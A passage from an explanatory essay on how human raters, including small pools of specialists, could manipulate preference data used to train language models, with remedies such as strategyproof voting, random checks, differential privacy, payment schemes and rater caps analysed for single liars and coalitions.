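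Another specialist can review judgements that have no answer key. Lyu and colleagues accepted a rubric only when two physicians approved it, and about a quarter of the rubrics needed more than one round of revision. The project used only 632 hours of physician time, or about five and a half minutes per finished example. Those minutes had to cover three labels and at least two reviews, which left little time to notice a subtle slant. In a very small field, the reviewer may also be part of the scheme. If two of the eight hand surgeons are conspiring and the developer picks one of the other seven at random to check a conspirator's work, the chance of picking the accomplice is one in seven.

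Statistical checks can find experts who are unusually harsh or lenient overall. Borgohain and Mariathas found few in HealthBench. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in whether they marked a criterion as met, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria explained another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and the votes of a physician who lied about only one treatment could go unnoticed within that share.

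Honest disagreement makes such lies harder to find. The mental health experts who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). Suppose an honest expert would agree with a second reviewer 74% of the time. If this expert lies about one comparison in ten, agreement falls to about 69%. A developer would need to double-check more than 300 comparisons to distinguish that drop reliably from chance. This is fewer than the roughly 1,400 in the earlier example of Anthropic's crowdworkers, but each check takes another scarce specialist's time.

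Specialists may also have more to lose if caught manipulating their ratings. A developer usually knows their names and qualifications, and a doctor's reputation is worth far more than a rating job at $24 an hour, the rate in the ClinAlign project. This risk should discourage lies that a colleague could disprove, such as approving a dangerous dose. It is a much weaker deterrent when a surgeon exaggerates a preference for operating early, because even an expert reviewer may see only a difference of professional opinion.

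## Training rules and payments that limit manipulation

A reviewer can rarely prove that a surgeon has exaggerated a preference for operating, so developers may do better to remove the reason for exaggerating. Theorists have proposed changing how training turns ratings into a model, or making raters pay for their influence or earn it. Most of these methods work well against a single dishonest rater, but less well when raters form coalitions, when some raters have outsized influence, or when a subject has few raters.

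### Voting on each choice separately

Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that a rater's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of its features. They treat everything the finished model will do as a long list of choices between two answers. Each choice gives users a little more or less of features such as bluntness and politeness. Averaging these effects over the list gives one number per feature, which measures how much more or less of it the model delivers than coin tosses would. They call this set of numbers the model's impact. Two models with the same impact are worth the same to every rater, so a developer can compare impacts and ignore the models' parameters.

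This leads to a strategyproof rule. For each choice on the list, every rater votes for one of the two answers. The developer can then follow the majority, produce each answer in proportion to its votes, or use any other rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely. A rater's utility is a sum over the choices, and a vote on one choice affects only that part of the sum, so raters do best by always voting for the answer they prefer. Someone who mildly prefers blunt answers casts the same vote as someone who loves them, so nobody can exaggerate. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't forbid this rule, because it applies when raters may rank the possible models in any order, and here their utilities have to add up across choices.

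Random dictatorship is a special case in which the developer draws one rater for each choice and does what that rater prefers. If 60% of raters prefer blunt answers, the model gives blunt answers 60% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single trained model can reproduce the same impact, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't have to draw raters while the model is running.

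Ordinary RLHF comes close to this rule. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model's predictions match the raters' choices on average for each feature. A model that answers in those predicted proportions has the same impact as one that consults a randomly drawn rater each time. If every rater always picks the answer they prefer, the labels record only the direction of each preference, and lying can't help. But a rater who would honestly pick the blunt answer six times in ten can pick it every time, which raises the model's rate of blunt answers by 0.4/n, or 0.004 percentage points in a pool of 10,000. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such exaggeration always benefits the rater, and that the benefit always grows with the exaggeration. The gap between RLHF and the strategyproof rule shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive.

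The match also requires the model to answer in the predicted proportions. If training strongly favours higher reward, the model's answers instead depend on the ranking of the rewards, which raters can manipulate just as they can manipulate a Borda count.

Ignoring the strength of preferences can reduce welfare. In the Pell Grant example, always showing the information brings a net benefit of 120. Random dictatorship shows it a fifth of the time, for a benefit of 24, and a majority vote never shows it. In the worst case, random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare, because a small group may care intensely about something while most people slightly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four datasets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. The losses were smaller where people agreed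 more.

The proof also assumes that raters' preferences are known. A rater who has compared 65 pairs of answers hasn't voted on the millions of choices the model will face, so the developer has to infer those votes. Errors in the inference can again give raters a reason to exaggerate, as they do under the Pessimistic Median.

Coalitions can still gain by misreporting under random dictatorship. Suppose the drawn rater may choose any style, and two of the n raters have opposite favourites. One values blunt answers at 1 and polite ones at 0, the other does the reverse, and both value a compromise style at 0.9. If both report honestly, each expects 1/n from their two ballots, because each gains only when their own ballot is drawn. If both name the compromise, each expects 0.9 × 2/n, or 1.8/n.

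For two people in a pool of 10,000, this gain is trivial. For 1,000 people, half of each type, the value of their combined ballots to each member rises from 5% to 9% of what is at stake. The lie might also help everyone else, if they like the compromise too. When each choice has only two answers, raters can trade votes instead, as in the earlier example of bullet points and jokes. Under majority vote, that trade is unlikely to change the result unless many raters join in. Under random dictatorship, even one pair gains a little, because every vote changes the proportions.

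A rater acting alone has no reason to lie under these rules, no matter how few raters there are or how unequal their weights, as long as the developer fixes the weights before collecting ratings. Each of eight hand surgeons would still decide an eighth of the choices about hands. In ordinary RLHF, the weights depend on how many labels each person supplies, so a rater can gain by submitting extra labels, even honest ones.

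### Random checks

*Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, by Núñez and Pivato, proposes discouraging dishonest votes with occasional random checks, much as tax audits discourage evasion. Voters rank the options, and with probability 1 − q the usual rule, such as the Borda count, picks the winner. With probability q, the organiser instead draws one voter and two options at random, and the option that voter ranked higher wins. If the voter lied about which of the two they prefer, they get the one they like less.

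The rater in the earlier example likes chatty answers best, then blunt, then polite, and is tempted to vote for blunt because chatty has no chance. If the three styles are worth 1, 0.7 and 0 to this rater, the rater loses 0.3 by lying when a check draws this rater (probability q/n) and the pair of chatty and blunt (probability 1/3), so the expected loss is 0.1q/n. The expected gain is 0.7 times the probability that one vote makes blunt beat polite.

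If 10,000 other raters are known to lean 52 to 48 towards polite, that chance is about 1.3 in a million, and a check rate of 9% is enough to make honesty the best strategy. With 20,000 raters, a check rate of 0.004% is enough. The developer can then use the intended rule almost every time without giving anyone a reason to lie.

Núñez and Pivato prove that this works for any rule based on rankings if everyone believes that the chance of a near-tie falls faster than 1/n. Unlike the large-market theorems, their result allows voters to believe that other people's votes are correlated. But it excludes some ordinary beliefs. A rater who thinks that polite could get anything from 45% to 55% of the vote puts the chance of a tie at about 10/n. The rater then gains about 3.5/n by lying, while the checks can make the rater lose at most 0.1/n, even if the developer uses nothing else. The n cancels, so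 no pool is large enough for the checks to outweigh the gain. Checks work best when opinion clearly leans one way, which is also when lies are least likely to matter.

Checks are also weak against coalitions. In the pool of 10,000 that leans 52 to 48, deterring a coalition of 100 would take a check rate of about 90%, and no rate would deter a coalition of 200. With eight raters, near-ties are common, and a theorem about very large electorates does not help.

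Núñez and Pivato have an extension that recovers the strength of preferences, which is lost when people vote on each choice. Voters also rank lotteries, such as a 60% chance of a polite model and a 40% chance of a chatty one. Someone who exaggerates how much they dislike polite answers will rank some of these lotteries wrongly, and a check may then give them the lottery they like less. The developer can recover utilities as precisely as they like, but more precision requires voters to rank more lotteries, which is a lot to ask of someone paid to compare chatbot replies.

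### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a standard for releasing results without exposing individuals' data. A procedure meets it if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ρ), where the designer chooses the privacy parameter ρ. McSherry and Talwar pointed out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that people who can barely affect a result have little reason to lie about their data.

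The proof takes one line, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), a set of lecture notes, shows. Expected utility is a sum of utilities multiplied by probabilities. If a lie multiplies each probability by at most exp(ρ), it multiplies expected utility by at most exp(ρ) too. With utilities between 0 and 1, the gain is then at most

exp(ρ) − 1

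For a coalition of c members, we can change one member's data at a time and multiply the factors, so each member gains at most exp(cρ) − 1. *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (2014) proves a similar result for a weaker kind of privacy that allows for people's uncertainty about each other. The coalition's lies also can't reduce any probability by more than the same factor, and combining the two limits tightens the bound to (exp(cρ) − 1)/(exp(cρ) + 1).

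| Liars, with ρ = 0.01 | Standard limit on each liar's gain | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 65% | 24% |
| 200 | none | 76% |

These limits hold whatever the other raters report, so the raters don't need to be independent or numerous. McSherry and Talwar describe private mechanisms as automatically resilient to coalitions, but in a pool of 10,000 raters this protection is already weak against a coalition of 200, or 2%.

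Privacy requires randomness, which makes the model less responsive to honest raters as well. One simple private rule chooses blunt answers with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−ρL/2))

where L is the number of votes by which blunt leads polite. Switching one vote changes L by 2, which changes the odds by a factor of exp(ρ). With ρ = 0.01 and 10,000 raters split 52 to 48, the more popular style wins 88% of the time. With a million raters split the same way, it wins almost every time. If eight hand surgeons all agree, their choice wins only 51% of the time. The rule prevents them from manipulating the model by almost ignoring them.

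If the developer limits the effect of each label rather than each person, a rater who submits many labels can still have a large influence. Someone with 50 labels then counts as a coalition of 50 people, and for someone with thousands of labels the limit is meaningless. The developer has to limit the combined effect of everything a rater submits. If the same people rate for several rounds of training, these limits add up, so each person's possible influence grows.

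A more basic objection is that people gain as little from honesty as from lying. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013), a survey, notes that any report is approximately optimal under differential privacy. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) adds that people may then lie to keep their preferences secret. This is another version of the problem that raters with too little influence have little reason to read carefully.

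*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) proposes a remedy much like random checks, in which a second mechanism is occasionally used that leaves people worse off if they lie. Honesty then becomes strictly better than lying. For a fixed set of options and n people, the loss of accuracy falls in proportion to √(ln n / n), which is about 3% for 10,000 people if we ignore constants.

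### Charging for the effect on others

Economists have long used payments to make people reveal what they want. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to groups that share one model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The developer trains the model that maximises the groups' total reported value minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without payments, a group that places at least some value on every answer, but likes some better than others, can always gain by lying, for example by understating how much it values its least favourite answer.

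The remedy is to charge each group for the loss its participation causes the others:

charge = others' total value without the group − others' total value with it

Suppose three hospitals share a model. The first values a blunt model at $30,000 more than a polite one, and the other two each value a polite one at $10,000 more. The developer trains a blunt model and charges the first hospital $20,000, the amount the other two lose, which still leaves it $10,000 better off. If the second hospital claims $25,000 instead of $10,000, the polite model wins. The second hospital's participation then costs the first $30,000 and gains the third $10,000, so it owes $20,000 for a change worth $10,000 to it. With these charges, each hospital's net benefit equals the total benefit to all three minus an amount it can't affect, so it has a reason to report its value truthfully.

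Sun and colleagues tested this with two simulated groups, one valuing harmlessness and the other humour, and with a similar pair for summaries. A group that exaggerated its size or preferences got a model it liked better, but its charge rose by more than the benefit, and honesty was best in every case they tried. If errors distort the reported rewards by at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences.

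Two hospitals can defeat the scheme together. If the second and third each claim $100,000, the polite model wins, and it would still have won if either of them had been absent. Neither changes the result alone, so neither pays anything, and the first hospital loses $30,000. One hospital could do the same if it managed to register twice.

Firms have budgets, know roughly what a model is worth to them, and expect to share its cost, whereas paid raters expect to receive money. Sun and colleagues prove that, for common training methods, every payment rule that makes honesty always optimal equals this rule plus or minus an amount that the group's own report can't affect. A developer could use that amount to pay a wage, but a rater whose report changed the result might still owe more than the wage. If the change cost the other raters $2,000 in total, the rater would be charged $2,000, which is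 more than 70 hours' pay at $28 an hour. An outsider with enough money could also pay the charge.

The calculation also takes a lot of computation, since the developer must find out which model would have resulted without each participant. That requires three extra training runs for three hospitals and 10,000 for 10,000 raters. Sun and colleagues suggest using either checkpoints saved during the main run or shortened runs. Checkpoints add almost no computation but lose the exact guarantee, while shortened runs keep it but can produce negative charges.

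### Giving accurate raters more weight

Influence can itself be a reward. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study raters who report the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer later learns which answer was better, then multiplies each rater's weight by

1 − α × (average squared error)

where α sets how quickly weights change. A rater who thinks A has a 70% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Exaggerating costs weight, so honesty is optimal for a rater who wants as much weight as possible over time. Hao and Duan prove that the developer's total error exceeds that of the single most accurate rater by an amount that grows only as √T over T rounds. With a plain average, the excess can grow in proportion to T.

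The method rewards raters for predicting the truth, so it needs a known truth to check their reports against. It suits the traffic questions in Hao and Duan (2026), *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, because a navigation company could check drivers' reports against delayed data from California's network of nearly 40,000 road detectors. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check. If the developer treats the majority preference among customers as the truth, the method gives less weight to raters who report minority tastes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions payment schemes that compare raters' answers when nobody knows the truth, but a small payment won't deter a rater who has a lot to gain from changing the model.

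The guarantee also assumes that raters want weight for its own sake. A surgeon who wants the model to recommend operations could earn weight by rating honestly on many other subjects, then use it to bias the model's advice about hand problems.

Weighting raters by accuracy can even give some of them outsized influence. With 100 raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.2. If one rater's average squared error is 0.1 and another's is 0.3, the first gets about 67 times the weight of the second. This is sensible for traffic reports, where the best observer should count most, but on questions of taste it lets one rater sway the result, which a large pool was supposed to prevent.

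### Giving each group its share

When training follows the majority, a few votes can change all of a model's behaviour. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead make the model give each answer roughly as often as people rank it first. Pooled comparisons put an upper limit on the share of people who rank an answer first, though they don't reveal it exactly. Everyone who ranks an answer first must choose it over every rival, so that share can't exceed the answer's lowest win rate. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to this limit.

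Suppose 45% of raters rank polite first, then blunt, then chatty. Another 35% rank blunt first, then polite, then chatty, and the remaining 20% rank chatty first, then polite, then blunt. In head-to-head comparisons, the lowest win rate is 65% for polite, 35% for blunt and 20% for chatty. The model uses each style in proportion to its lowest win rate, so 54% of its answers are polite, 29% blunt and 17% chatty.

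If all the raters who like blunt answers best pretend to like polite ones least, the lowest win rate for polite answers falls to 45%, and the model gives blunt answers 35% of the time, 6 percentage points more than if those raters were honest. Under the Borda count, the same lie would make blunt answers the outright winner.

Kim and colleagues prove a general limit on such lies. If a group makes up a share w of the raters and its favourite's lowest win rate is u, then after any lie the model gives that favourite with probability at most

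u / (u + 1 − w)

In the example this is exactly 35%. The limit is never above (1 + w)/2, but that simpler figure is not very useful for small groups, since it is 50.5% for a group of 1%. Kim and colleagues also note that they limit how far a group can become over-represented but don't remove an individual's incentive to lie.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Manipulation by one group raised its favourite film's chance of being recommended by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF, and by about 0.1 points under a version of their method. The fully proportional version's recommendations were less popular. People preferred them to a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's. Developers can choose a compromise between the two, but Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always give every group some share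 and also always choose an option that beats every other by majority.

Varying answers at random to reflect different raters' preferences, as random dictatorship also does, suits questions of taste better than questions of fact. Users may not mind if a chatbot is blunt on some days and polite on others, but patients with the same injury would object if it recommended surgery to a random 40% of them.

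### Caps, panels and identity checks

Developers can also limit manipulation with ordinary precautions that aren't backed by theorems. The simplest is to cap each rater's total weight. In the earlier pool of 1,000 raters, where 20 people supply 80% of the labels, the effective number of raters is only 31. If those 20 supply 4,000 labels each, capping each rater's weight at 500 labels raises the effective number to about 170, and a cap of 100 raises it to about 800. The developer can keep all the labels and give each of a prolific rater's labels less weight. A cap on total weight does little for hand surgery, where each of eight raters has a large share of a small number of labels, so the developer would also have to set caps by subject.

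Bounded scales limit the size of each exaggeration but don't discourage it.

Assigning raters to comparisons at random makes coalitions less effective. If 1% of a large pool conspires and each comparison goes to five randomly chosen raters, the conspirators have a majority on about one comparison in 100,000. If raters can choose what to rate, the conspirators can have a majority on any comparison they like. Even under random assignment, a conspirator can decide a comparison on which the other raters split evenly. Random assignment also helps less in a small field. If two of eight surgeons conspire, they will form a majority on about 11% of randomly drawn panels of three.

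Most of these protections fail if one person can open many accounts, and a cap of 100 labels per account encourages people to do so. Identity checks therefore support the other measures, as do credential checks for specialist subjects. Developers can't rely on what raters say about themselves. Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, falsely claim the background or equipment that better-paid tasks require.

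Known-answer questions can expose raters who aren't paying attention or lack the expertise they claim. A strategic rater can answer these questions correctly and lie elsewhere, so the questions work best if they cover the subjects where lies would matter and raters can't tell them apart from real comparisons.

The table compares the remedies. P marks a result that follows from a theorem or worked counterexample under the assumptions above, and J marks a judgement.

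| Remedy | One rater | Coalition | Outsized rater | Thin subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on each choice, random dictatorship | No gain (P) | Can gain (P) | No gain if weights are fixed in advance (P) | No gain, but each rater keeps a large say (P) |
| Random checks | No gain if near-ties are rare enough (P) | Large ones can gain (P) | Probably weaker (J) | Little help (J) |
| Differential privacy | Small gain (P) | Limit weakens with size (P) | Small gain if it covers all of a rater's labels (P) | Small gain, but experts hardly count (P) |
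| Charges for effects on others | No gain (P) | Can gain (P) | No gain (P) | No gain (P), but impractical for paid raters (J) |
| Accuracy weights | No gain in weight (P), but can still steer the model (J) | Little help (J) | Can create one (P) | Needs an answer key (P) |
| Proportional alignment | Limited effect (P) | Limited effect if members share a favourite (P) | Limited by share of labels (J) | Loose limit (P) |
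| Caps, random panels and identity checks | Some help (J) | Some help (J) | Strong help (J) | Little help without more experts (J) |
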